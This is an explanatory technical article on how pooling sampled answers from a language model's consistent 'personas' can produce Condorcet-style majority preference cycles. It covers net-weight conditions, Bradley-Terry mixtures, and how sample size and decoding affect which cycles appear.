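# Majority preference cycles from sampled language model personas

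## What are sampled personas, majority preferences and preference cycles?

A preference cycle is a set of preferences between pairs of options that forms a loop, such as a over b, b over c, and c over a. Social choice theory, the study of how many people's preferences combine into one collective decision, has long dealt with these cycles because majority voting can produce them even when every voter ranks the options consistently. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can also produce a cycle. Researchers ask the model the same question many times and record the more frequent answer as its preference. If the answers come from several characters, each with its own consistent ranking, counting them amounts to holding a vote among the characters, which can produce a cycle in the same way.

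*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) points out that people already use language models to stand in for survey respondents, assist with peer review and answer ethical questions. Measuring a model's preferences in these areas usually produces a single ranking or score, but if the preferences form a cycle, there is no ranking to report.

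### From repeated answers to a preference

Most of the measurements use forced choice, in which the researcher offers two options and accepts only one of them as an answer. Three options make three pairs to ask about, and five options make ten. The options can be almost anything. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two jokes was funnier. Wasson, Song and colleagues described two moral violations and asked which was worse in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026).

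Forced choice doesn't allow the answers "neither" or "I don't mind". Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, stress that this imposes structure on the data before any testing, because every trial has a winner whether or not the chooser cared. This also applies to language models. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random. An even split between two options may therefore reflect indifference, or strong preferences that cancel out.

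A language model can give different answers to the same question because its output is sampled. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In ordinary use, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the step for the following token. The wording of the question and the order of the options also shift the probabilities, which is why Chawla and colleagues asked about every pair in four wordings and in both orders.

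The *choice probability* p(a,b) is the probability that a sampled answer picks a when the options are a and b. Each answer must pick one of the two, so p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. A researcher can estimate p(a,b) by asking many times and taking the share of answers that pick a. Wasson and colleagues read it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer, without repeating the question. They acknowledge that treating this probability as a preference is an assumption, and that the first token comes before any step-by-step reasoning the model might write.

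Choice probabilities are usually converted into preferences with a threshold of one half, so a counts as preferred to b if p(a,b) is above 1/2. The idea goes back to Block and Marschak. According to *CurmElo*, a paper on deriving rankings from forced choices, they counted a as at least as good as b when the chooser picks a at least 50% of the time. The psychologist Amos Tversky made the approach famous in 1969. He showed each participant all ten pairs of five gambles, 20 times per pair, and took the participant to prefer the gamble they chose more often in each pair.

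Applying the threshold to every pair of options gives the *majority relation*, the list of which option beats which. Regenwetter and colleagues criticize the threshold rule for treating choice probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same preference.

### Rankings, transitivity and cycles

A *ranking* lists the options from best to worst without ties. For example, abc puts a first, b second and c last. Three options have six possible rankings. A relation is *transitive* if it places x above z whenever it places x above y and y above z. Every ranking is transitive. Each of the three pairs formed by a, b and c has two possible winners, so there are eight possible combinations of results. Six of these match the six rankings. The other two are cycles. In one, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and in the other, all three results are reversed. With three options and no ties, a majority relation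 is therefore either a ranking or a cycle.

A *majority cycle*, also called a Condorcet cycle, occurs when majority preferences form a circle, as when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The definition needs only three options, because any longer circle without ties contains a circle of three. For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a circle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form one.

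Transitivity matters because the notion of utility depends on it. Saying that a chooser values a more than b assumes that each option can be given a number, with the preferred option getting the larger one. In a cycle, the number for a would have to exceed the number for b, which exceeds the number for c, which exceeds the number for a, and this is impossible. There is also a practical argument, traditionally called the money pump, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) set out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and who holds b, would pay a little to exchange it for a, a little more to exchange a for c, and a little more again to exchange c for b. The person then holds b again, but has less money.

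For choices that vary from trial to trial, researchers often test transitivity through a condition on the choice probabilities. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires, for any three options, that

if p(a,b) ≥ 1/2 and p(b,c) ≥ 1/2, then p(a,c) ≥ 1/2.

In forced choice, this condition is equivalent to transitivity of the relation "wins at least half the time", which is the same as the majority relation when no pair is tied. If the condition fails, a wins at least half the time against b, and b wins at least half the time against c, but p(a,c) is below 1/2. Since p(c,a) = 1 − p(a,c), option c beats a, which completes the cycle. Conversely, a majority cycle satisfies both premises and violates the conclusion. If p(a,b) is exactly 1/2 while b beats c and c beats a, the condition fails although only two of the three pairs have a strict winner.

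### Condorcet's three voters

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described how voters with consistent preferences can produce an inconsistent majority preference. The observation is named after him, though Chawla and colleagues trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The smallest example has three voters and three options.

| Voter's ranking | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
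|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | b | a |
| bca | b | b | c |
| cab | a | c | c |
| Majority | a, by 2 to 1 | b, by 2 to 1 | c, by 2 to 1 |

Each voter's row follows from a ranking, so each voter is transitive, but the majority result in the bottom row doesn't follow from any ranking. Each voter loses exactly one vote, on a different question, so a different pair of voters forms the majority each time. This change in membership makes the cycle possible. If the same two voters had won all three votes, the result would have been consistent, because two people who agree on every pair share a ranking.

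Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that students of social choice do not usually call majority rule irrational for producing cycles like the one in the table, whereas a cycle in one person's choices looks like a fault in that person. They also show that the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a buyer who knows nothing about computers consults several consumer magazines and, for each pair of computers, chooses the one that most of the magazines recommend. The buyer is one person choosing for their own benefit, yet the choices can cycle even though every magazine ranks the computers consistently.

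### One chooser with three rankings

One person's repeated choices can produce the same kind of cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example. Jim, a doctoral student, meets his dissertation adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places on campus. He offers each pair 30 times. She picks the alumni center (a) over the business library (b) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (c) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. By majority rule, her preferences form a cycle, and Jim begins to doubt her rationality.

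She explains that she always picks the nearer place but does not always start from the same building. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni center, and the places rank abc by distance. On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and the order is bca. On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop, and the order is cab. These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, with days of the week in place of people. a is nearer than b on two of the three days, b is nearer than c on two, and c is nearer than a on two. She followed her rule at every meeting, and a ranking by distance from any one location cannot contain a cycle.

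Jim also considers moving to another student's adviser, who chose a over b in 90% of cases, b over c in 90%, and a over c in 70%. These figures give a transitive majority relation, with a ranked first, b second and c third. But no schedule of buildings could produce them if this adviser, too, always picked the nearest place. For c to be nearer than a on some day, either b must be nearer than a that day or c must be nearer than b. Each of those happens on only 10% of days, so c can be nearer than a on at most 20% of days. The adviser should therefore have picked a over c at least 80% of the time. The threshold at one half wrongly flags the adviser with a consistent rule and wrongly passes the one whose choices cannot come from such a rule.

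Jim conflated what Regenwetter and colleagues call variability and structural inconsistency. A chooser's preferences can change over time and still be coherent at each moment. The story is persuasive partly because the adviser tells Jim her timetable. From his tallies alone, he could not have ruled out an adviser who really has circular preferences but chooses against them by mistake a third of the time, since she would also produce 20 out of 30 on every pair.

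*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) gave an early account of how cycles arise within one person. May argued that in many economic situations utility theory could not represent individuals' actual preferences, even approximately, and offered a framework that predicts circular preferences when people judge by many criteria. In his experiment, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit recount it, 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners described by intelligence, looks and wealth. The candidates ranked abc on intelligence, bca on looks and cab on wealth, so a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each on two of the three criteria. Seventeen students had circular preferences, all in the direction that follows from counting criteria. Carelessness alone is unlikely to have produced that agreement. The other 45 gave transitive rankings, 21 of them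 based on intelligence alone.

The same three orders produce a circle for May's students and for Jim's adviser, but in different ways. On May's reading, a student in the circular group weighs all three criteria in each comparison, so the student's own choices are circular. The adviser uses one ranking per meeting, and the circle appears only in Jim's tallies.

### Personas as the voters

A language model resembles the adviser if its answers come from different rankings on different occasions. The word for the source of such a ranking is *persona*: a character that the model answers as, treated as a stable pattern of preferences in its answers. A *persona mixture* is the set of personas a model may answer as, together with the probability, or weight, of each. If every persona always picks the option that it ranks higher, the choice probability is a simple sum:

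p(a,b) = the total weight of the personas that rank a above b.

Regenwetter and colleagues apply the same model to people, with passing states of mind in place of personas. If the rankings abc, bca and cab each have a weight of one third, every majority in the cycle is two thirds, as in the adviser example. A user who asks a language model a single question gets one persona's answer and can't see the cycle, which appears only when a researcher pools many answers.

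Personas are a sensible unit of analysis if, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) assumes, modern models produce text by simulating characters and the preferences a model displays belong to whichever character is active. The default character is the helpful assistant that developers train the model to portray. A prompt can replace it with one that may have quite different preferences. In that paper, the "evil" persona's task rankings have a weak negative correlation overall with the assistant's. Such variety is unsurprising because a model learns from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many raters who may apply different standards to the same comparison (Chawla and colleagues).

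This supports the idea that one model can display several sets of preferences. But Gilg and colleagues used instructions to elicit each persona, one at a time, so this does not establish that a model with no persona prompt moves between sets of preferences from one sample to the next, as a mixture requires. Testing that would mean checking whether repeated answers to an unchanged question also divide into a few consistent rankings.

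Describing a model as having personas implies nothing about what happens inside it. A persona in this sense doesn't need a name, biography or separate machinery, and two characters that rank the options identically count as one persona, however differently they talk. When Chawla and colleagues write about a model's preferences, they mean that its behaviour can be explained as if it came from preference orderings, and they don't claim to explain the mechanism. Wasson and colleagues likewise test whether a model's choices have the structure that a ranking would give them, without assuming anything about the process that generated the choices.

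A mixture of personas does not always produce a cycle. If personas with the rankings abc, bca and cab have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.8 each, but c beats a with probability only 0.4. The majority ranking is therefore abc, the same as that of the persona with the largest weight.

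## How can consistent personas produce a majority cycle?

A mixture of the rankings abc, bca and cab can produce a majority cycle, depending on their weights. The exact boundary between weights that produce a cycle and weights that don't is easiest to find for *deterministic personas*, which always choose the option higher in their own ranking. Personas that sometimes choose against their own ranking can produce a cycle in situations where deterministic ones cannot. Numerical examples without a cited source are original calculations.

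### The net-weight condition

The six rankings of three options form three pairs of exact opposites: abc and cba, bca and acb, cab and bac. Opposite rankings disagree about every pair of options. If a model answers half the time as an abc persona and half the time as a cba persona, its answers split evenly on every question. If one of the two has more weight, only the surplus affects which option wins. This surplus is the *net weight* of a ranking, its own weight minus the weight of its exact reverse. Let

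x = weight of abc − weight of cba,

y = weight of bca − weight of acb,

z = weight of cab − weight of bac.

A net weight can be negative. If x is −0.1, cba outweighs abc by ten percentage points.

The margin of a over b is the share of answers that pick a minus the share that pick b. The two shares add up to 1, so the margin equals 2p(a,b) − 1, and it is positive exactly when a beats b. The rankings abc and cab place a above b, while bca places b above a, so x and z count towards a's margin and y counts against it. The same reasoning for the other two pairs gives

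2p(a,b) − 1 = x − y + z,

2p(b,c) − 1 = x + y − z,

2p(c,a) − 1 = −x + y + z.

A cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a requires all three margins to be positive. The first is positive when y is less than x + z, the second when z is less than x + y, and the third when x is less than y + z. Adding the first two margins gives 2x, so x must be positive, and the other two sums show the same for y and z. In the opposite cycle all three margins are negative, and the same argument applies with the signs reversed. A majority cycle therefore exists exactly when x, y and z have the same sign and each is smaller in absolute value than the sum of the other two.

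Suppose a model answers as six personas with the weights in this table.

| Ranking and its reverse | Weights | Net weight | Effect on a over b | Effect on b over c | Effect on c over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc, cba | 35%, 10% | x = 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| bca, acb | 25%, 5% | y = 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| cab, bac | 20%, 5% | z = 0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Margin | | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
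| Choice probability | | | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

All three net weights are positive, and the largest, 0.25, is less than the sum of the other two, 0.35, so the majority relation is a cycle. This happens even though all six possible rankings occur and none of them is cyclic.

The weakest majority is c's win over a. Three of the rankings place c above a (bca, cab and cba), and together they have 55% of the weight. Moving five percentage points from bca to abc reduces this to 50%, so a and c tie. Moving one more point breaks the cycle, and the majority ranking becomes abc, even though the abc persona has only 41% of the weight. Taking weight from acb and bac instead would not break the cycle, because they already place a above c. If abc took all ten of their points, it would reach 45%, and the choice probabilities would be 0.65, 0.70 and 0.55.

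Different mixtures can also have the same net weights. If abc has 45%, cba 20%, bca 20% and cab 15%, then x, y and z are again 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, so the choice probabilities match those in the table. Pairwise answers about three options therefore determine the net weights but not the weights of the individual personas.

Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, proved an equivalent condition for voters. The majority relation is transitive if the rankings with positive net weight fit on a single line of options, or if one of them outweighs the other two combined. They credit earlier proofs to Miller, Slutsky, and Gaertner and Heinecke, but complain that these authors treated the result as a technicality with little bearing on real politics. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, call the two cases net value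 restriction and net preference majority. They add that neither case is necessary for transitive majorities if individuals can have preferences other than complete rankings, so the condition depends on each persona ranking the options without ties.

Because opposite rankings cancel, a small part of the mixture can decide the result. Suppose 90% of the weight is spread evenly over the six rankings, so it adds nothing to any margin. If the other 10% belongs to an abc persona, the majority ranking is abc, with each majority at 0.55. If that 10% is divided equally between abc, bca and cab, the majorities form a cycle, each at about 0.517. Feld and Grofman emphasize the first possibility, arguing that a small group with coherent preferences can give a large electorate a consistent majority ranking if everyone else's preferences are random.

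With more than three options, the condition applies to each set of three, since any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Checking a set means removing the other options from every persona's ranking and adding up the weights of the personas that now have the same order. For example, two personas that differ only in where they place a fourth option d are counted together when checking a, b and c for a cycle.

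### Where the cyclic part comes from

Mixing personas can produce a majority cycle even though none of them has circular preferences. A decomposition in Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* helps explain how. It splits any set of margins into a ranking part and a cyclic part. In the ranking part, each option has a score and the margin between two options is the difference between their scores, so the margins around a cycle add up to zero. With three options, the remaining cyclic part is the same at every step of the cycle, so it equals one third of the sum of the three margins.

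Under the decomposition, even a single persona with the ranking abc has a cyclic part. Its margins for a over b, b over c and c over a are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. The cyclic part is therefore 1/3 at each step, and the ranking part is 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. At the last step, the ranking part outweighs the cyclic part and the persona picks a over c, so its choices are transitive. The rankings bca and cab have the same cyclic part, but their −4/3 falls at different steps. If the three personas have equal weights, their ranking parts cancel, leaving only the cyclic part. Every margin is then 1/3, which corresponds to a choice probability of two thirds. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gets the same margins by averaging three raters' win-loss tables.

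The reverse rankings contribute −1/3 per step, so the cyclic part of any mixture is (x + y + z)/3. In the six-persona example, the cyclic part is 0.20, and the ranking part is 0, 0.10 and −0.10 on the three steps, too small to reverse any of them. As Singh and Davidov stress, choices can have a cyclic part and still be transitive.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses such a case from a snack experiment, in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. The majority ranking is KitKat, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks. But the choices violate *strong stochastic transitivity*, which says that if a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This would require KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks at least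 84% of the time.

Si shows that a mixture of people with fixed rankings could have produced these figures. Of these people, 58% rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 23% rank Fruit Snacks first and M&M's last, 16% rank Fruit Snacks first and KitKat last, and 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last. With KitKat as a, M&M's as b and Fruit Snacks as c, the net weights are 0.42, −0.03 and 0.23, which don't all have the same sign, so there is no cycle. The cyclic part is about 0.21 per step, slightly more than in the six-persona example, but the ranking part is much stronger here. Mixing can therefore distort choice probabilities considerably without producing a cycle.

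### How strong a cycle can be

In a mixture of consistent rankings, the majorities in a cycle can't all be large. In a cycle of n options, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on until the last beats the first. A ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of these n steps, because agreeing with all of them would place the first option above itself. The choice probabilities of the n steps add up to the weighted average number of steps that the personas agree with, so their sum is at most n − 1. The weakest majority can't exceed the average of these probabilities, so it is at most (n − 1)/n.

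The weakest majority in a cycle can be at most two thirds for three options, three quarters for four and four fifths for five. With n options, a mixture reaches this ceiling by giving equal weight to the n rankings that each start at a different option and follow the cycle round. For three options, these are abc, bca and cab. Usiskin was apparently the first to ask how large the weakest majority could be, in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (1964), and he described this part of the answer as very easy to show.

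With three options, the choice probabilities around the circle add up to at most 2, so a very strong majority on one pair means a weak one on another. If one probability is 0.99, the other two total at most 1.01, so at least one of them is 0.505 or less. This limit is another form of the triangle inequality, which researchers can use to test whether choices could come from a mixture of rankings.

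Usiskin's harder result covers options whose values vary independently, so that how much a persona likes a doesn't help predict how much it likes b or c. The ceiling for three options is then about 0.618 instead of 0.667. It is exactly 2/3 for four options and approaches 3/4 as the number of options grows. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) describes a set of four dice, named after the statistician Bradley Efron, that reaches the four-option ceiling. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has only 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each roll of all four dice ranks them from highest to lowest without ties, so the dice amount to a mixture of consistent rankings.

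Cycles with near-unanimous majorities require a different process. In a model proposed by Makhijani and Ugander, several sets of scores settle each comparison by majority vote. With three sets, the model can represent arbitrarily strong cycles. The vote takes place within each comparison, as it appeared to for May's students. In a persona mixture, only one persona answers each question, so the ceiling applies.

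### Two personas, or one with most of the weight

Two deterministic personas never produce a majority cycle, for any rankings of any number of options. If one persona has more weight, its preference wins every comparison, so the majority relation is the same as its ranking. If their weights are equal, every disagreement is a tie, and one option beats another only when both personas prefer it. A cycle would then have to appear in both personas' rankings, which is impossible because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

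Ties can still violate weak stochastic transitivity. If abc and cab each have half the weight, the model picks b over c half the time and c over a half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity would then require it to pick b over a at least half the time, but it always picks a over b.

A single deterministic persona with more than half the weight also rules out a cycle. Its weight alone gives a majority to whichever option it prefers in each pair, so the majority relation matches its ranking regardless of how many other personas there are or how they rank the options. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) give an example close to the boundary in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. The ranking abc has a weight of 1/2 + 2ε, where ε is a small positive number, while bca and cab each have 1/4 − ε. Option a then beats c with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which prevents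 a cycle however small ε is. A sample of answers can fail to show such a small majority.

If no persona has a majority of the weight, a third persona can produce a cycle even if its own weight is tiny. Feld and Grofman give an example in which all but one of an odd number of voters are divided equally between abc and bca, and the last voter has the ranking cab. Similarly, personas abc and bca might each have 49.5% of the weight and cab 1%. Then a beats b with probability 0.505, b beats c with 0.99, and c beats a with 0.505. The first two personas agree that b beats c but cancel out on the other two pairs, so the third persona decides both of those and completes the cycle.

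### Personas that sometimes choose the lower option

Deterministic personas are an idealization. A *graded persona* has one consistent ranking but chooses the higher option only with some probability, which increases with the gap between the options. The standard formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each option has a score, written θ, and

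p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₐ − θ_b))).

The persona's choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two options' scores. It picks either option with probability 0.50 if the gap is 0, and the higher-scoring one with probability about 0.62 if the gap is 0.5, 0.73 if it is 1, and 0.98 if it is 4. As the gap grows, the persona goes from close to indifferent to almost deterministic.

A single Bradley-Terry persona can't produce a cycle. Option a beats b only if a has the higher score, so a cycle would require an option to score higher than itself. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that the model also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If a scores higher than b and b higher than c, the gap between a and c is larger than either of the other two gaps, so p(a,c) is the largest of the three probabilities. Makhijani and Ugander show that cycles are also impossible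 in other models where the chooser adds independent, identically distributed noise to each score and picks the option with the higher total. The noise favors neither option, so the one with the higher score wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues model a language model's answers as a mixture of such choosers. For each comparison, the mixture samples one set of scores according to the weights and then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to choose between the two options. The probability of choosing an option is therefore a weighted average of the personas' probabilities.

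Two personas of this kind can produce a cycle, even if one has far more than half the weight. Suppose persona 1 has 26% of the weight and the ranking abc, with a gap of 4 between a and b and between b and c. Persona 2 has 74% of the weight and the reverse ranking, cba, with gaps of 0.5.

| | Weight | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1: abc, gaps of 4 | 26% | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.0003 |
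| Persona 2: cba, gaps of 0.5 | 74% | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.731 |
| Mixture | | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.541 |

A majority prefers option a to b, b to c, and c to a. If the personas were deterministic, persona 2's preference would prevail in every comparison, and the majority ranking would be c, b, a.

Persona 1 has less weight than persona 2 but chooses more consistently, so it wins when the gaps are small. Its probability of choosing a over b is 0.482 above one half, which multiplied by its weight gives 0.125. Persona 2's is 0.122 below one half, which multiplied by its weight gives 0.091. So a beats b, and b beats c by the same figures. Between a and c, each persona's gap is twice as large. Persona 1 was already choosing its favourite 98% of the time, so its contribution rises only to 0.130. Persona 2 was choosing less consistently, so the larger gap has more effect, and its contribution almost doubles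 to 0.171. Persona 2 therefore wins this comparison, and c beats a, which completes the cycle.

The cycle arises because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as it approaches 1. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the score gap, averaging the personas' probabilities would be equivalent to averaging their scores, which always gives a ranking. With the gaps in this example, a cycle appears when persona 1 has between about 20.3% and 31.6% of the weight. The majority ranking is cba below that range and abc above it.

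Persona 2's 74% does not protect against a cycle, and the noisy-score version of the Bradley-Terry model gives another explanation of why. In that version, one draw of noise for all three options puts them in a definite order, so a graded persona's pairwise choices are the same as those of a mixture of deterministic rankings. Persona 2 leans towards cba so weakly that it produces that order in only about 32% of draws, which is about 23% of the whole mixture. The order abc has about 30%, mostly from persona 1. No single ranking has close to half the weight, and the net weights of abc, bca and cab are about 0.069, 0.076 and 0.076, which meet the condition for a cycle. The (n − 1)/n ceiling still holds because the choices are equivalent to a mixture of rankings.

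A graded persona can still guarantee a transitive result if its preferences are strong enough. Suppose it has weight w and chooses the option it ranks higher with probability at least q in every pair. It then contributes at least w × q to that option's choice probability, so the majority relation must match its ranking if w × q is above one half. A persona with a weight of 74% needs to choose the higher option about 68% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.73. A persona with a weight of 60% needs to do so more than 83% of the time.

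Cycles between two Bradley-Terry personas are also limited in form and strength. They occur only if the personas rank the three options in exactly opposite orders. For example, the rankings abc and bca cannot produce a cycle. Both put b over c, so a cycle would need a to beat b and c to beat a. But if persona 1's preference for a over b outweighs persona 2's preference for b over a, then a also beats c, because persona 1's gap is larger between a and c than between a and b, and persona 2's is smaller. The other pairs of rankings that are not opposites fail for similar reasons. Even with opposite rankings, the weakest majority in a cycle stays below about 0.547 for any choice of weights and gaps, while three deterministic personas can reach two thirds.

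Two such personas can't produce a cycle if they have equal weights. In that case, a beats b exactly when persona 1 is more likely to pick a than persona 2 is to pick b. Because both personas use the same formula, this happens exactly when persona 1's gap in favour of a is larger than persona 2's gap in favour of b, which means that a has the higher total score across the two personas. The majority relation therefore ranks the options by total score and can't contain a cycle. In the example, if each persona's lowest option scores zero, the totals are 8 for a, 4.5 for b and 1 for c, so the majority ranking becomes abc.

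This protection depends on both personas converting score gaps into probabilities in the same way. Chawla and colleagues give each persona its own probability, α, of ignoring the scores and flipping a fair coin. The choice probability is then α/2 plus (1 − α) times the Bradley-Terry probability. Because coin flips favour neither option, a persona that flips a coin 20% of the time has 80% of its usual influence on the margins. Two personas with equal weights can therefore behave like two with unequal weights. Suppose persona 1 has the ranking abc, very large gaps and an α of 0.2, so it picks the higher-ranked option 90% of the time in every pair. Persona 2 has the ranking cba, gaps of 1.5 and no coin flips. With equal weights, the majority preferences form a cycle in which a beats b and b beats c with probability of about 0.541 each, and c beats a with probability of about 0.526.

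Requiring each persona to be more consistent does not always prevent a majority cycle. *A geometric examination of majorities based on difference in support* (Baron, Diss and colleagues, 2014) studies voters who express preferences as numbers between 0 and 1, which can represent either intensities or probabilities. The paper cites a proof covering a broad family of versions of stochastic transitivity. For every version in the family, averaging voters who each satisfy it can produce non-transitive results, even with two equally weighted voters. In the paper's own example, three equally weighted voters all satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The first always follows the ranking abc, and the other two have graded preferences based on bca and cab. Their average preferences form a cycle, with 0.63 for a over b, 0.60 for b over c and 0.53 for c over a.

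Three equally weighted personas can produce a majority cycle even if each follows the plain Bradley-Terry formula. This happens when their rankings are abc, bca and cab, with the same gap between neighbouring options in each. Two personas then favour a over b by a single gap, and the third favours b over a by a double gap. Doubling a gap less than doubles its effect on the choice probability because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens, so the two personas outweigh the third. The same holds for the other two pairs, so a cycle occurs at any gap size. Each majority is about 0.655 with gaps of 4, close to the ceiling of 2/3, but only about 0.505 with gaps of 0.5.

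## How do sample size and decoding affect the cycles that appear?

Whether a majority cycle exists depends on the choice probabilities, but a researcher who samples answers sees only counts. With few answers per pair, the less probable option may win the count, which can hide a real cycle or create a false one. The result also depends on how the software picks tokens and how the researcher combines answers to different versions of a question.

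### The majority of k answers

Suppose a researcher collects k answers for each pair and calls the option chosen more often the winner. An odd k rules out ties. These winners form a sample majority relation, which may differ from the true majority relation that the choice probabilities define.

As k grows, the share of answers that pick a gets closer to p(a,b). If p(a,b) is above one half, the share eventually stays above one half too. The sample relation therefore converges on the true one, provided no pair is exactly tied. This means more data can be expected to remove a cycle only if the true relation is transitive. Tsetlin and colleagues note that if the true relation is a cycle, the probability that a sample shows the same cycle approaches one as the sample grows.

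Small majorities can take many answers to identify. To have a 95% chance of finding the right winner of a pair, a researcher needs roughly 65 independent answers if the probability of choosing that winner is 0.60, 270 if it is 0.55 and 6,800 if it is 0.51. The six-persona mixture from the previous section has a true cycle with majorities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.55. With 11 independent answers per pair, only 41% of samples show that cycle, and most show a ranking instead. The cycle appears in about 83% of samples with 101 answers per pair, and in more than 99% with 1,001.

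### One persona per answer or one per round

When the rankings abc, bca and cab have equal weights, each preference in the majority cycle (a over b, b over c, and c over a) has a probability of two thirds. Suppose each question is asked in a new conversation, with a new persona drawn for each answer. With one answer per pair, the true cycle appears with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, so the researcher sees a cycle a third of the time.

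Rubinstein and Segal (2012) proved in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* that no other mixture of rankings makes a cycle more likely when each pair is answered once. Every ranking agrees with either one or two of the cycle's three steps, so the probabilities of the three steps add up to between 1 and 2. For a given total, a cycle is most likely when the three probabilities are equal. The most favorable totals are 1 and 2, which make each probability 1/3 or 2/3. Even the mixture most prone to cycles therefore gives transitive answers two thirds of the time. Rubinstein and Segal warn that observing few cycles doesn't prove that a chooser has one fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes.

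With three answers per pair, the right option wins the count with probability 20/27, and a cycle appears with probability (20/27)³ + (7/27)³, or about 0.42. The probability of a cycle tends to 1 as k, the number of answers per pair, grows.

If one persona answers all three questions, its answers follow its ranking, so a single round never produces a cycle. Cycles return if a new persona answers each round and the researcher adds up the answers across rounds.

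| Answers per pair | Chance of a cycle, new persona for each answer | Chance of a cycle, one persona per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 51 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Let q be the probability that the wrong option wins the count for a given pair. With a new persona for each answer, the chance of a cycle is (1 − q)³ + q³, which equals 1 − 3q + 3q². With one persona per round, it is 1 − 3q, because two pairs can't both come out wrong. For example, only bca places b above a, so b wins that count only if bca answered more than half the rounds. Only cab places c above b, so c wins that count only if cab answered more than half, and both can't happen in the same sample. The columns differ by 3q², which shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

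The choice probabilities alone don't determine how the answers to different pairs depend on each other. Whatever that dependence is, the chance that at least one pair comes out wrong is at most the sum of the three separate chances, which is 3q here. Tsetlin and Regenwetter (2003) derive upper and lower bounds on the chance that a random sample gives the correct majority relation in *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations*.

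If the same persona answers throughout the experiment, no cycle appears, however many answers the researcher collects. A fixed persona prompt might keep the persona constant, and so might asking all the questions in one conversation, since the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. Experiments on people have a similar problem, because participants may remember their earlier choices. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend separating the questions with enough unrelated ones, called decoys, to make the answers independent. With a language model, starting a new conversation for each question removes the memory without decoys.

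If a chooser has only partial memory, the order of the questions alone can determine whether it produces cycles. Rubinstein and Segal consider a chooser who compares a with b, then b with c, then c with a, and remembers how it valued an option only until the next comparison. Suppose a is worth 3 or 0 with equal probability, b is always worth 2 and c is always worth 1. A quarter of the time, the chooser values a at 3 in the first comparison and at 0 in the last, which produces a cycle. If it instead compares b with c, then c with a, then a with b, it still remembers its value for a in the last comparison, so no cycle can occur.

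### False cycles from near-even choices

If every choice probability is exactly one half, no option has a majority over any other. With an odd number k of independent answers per pair, each pair still has a winner, and either option is equally likely to win. For three options, all eight combinations of winners are equally likely, and two of them are cycles. A cycle therefore appears a quarter of the time, whether k is 1 or 1,001.

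The even splits may come from two equally weighted personas, one with the ranking abc and the other cba. If only one of them answers throughout each round, the false cycles disappear, because the sample relation matches the ranking that appeared in more rounds.

False cycles become more common as the number of options grows. With five options, as in Tversky's experiment with gambles, the ten pairs have 1,024 possible combinations of winners, and only 120 of them are rankings. If all ten pairs were tied, independent answers would produce a ranking about 12% of the time and at least one cycle otherwise.

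Near-ties can also produce false cycles. Suppose the true majority ranking is abc and each pairwise majority is 0.52. With 21 independent answers per pair, a false cycle appears about 24% of the time, almost as often as with exact ties. With 1,001 answers per pair, the figure falls to about 9%. If the majorities are 0.70, it is below 3% with just 21 answers.

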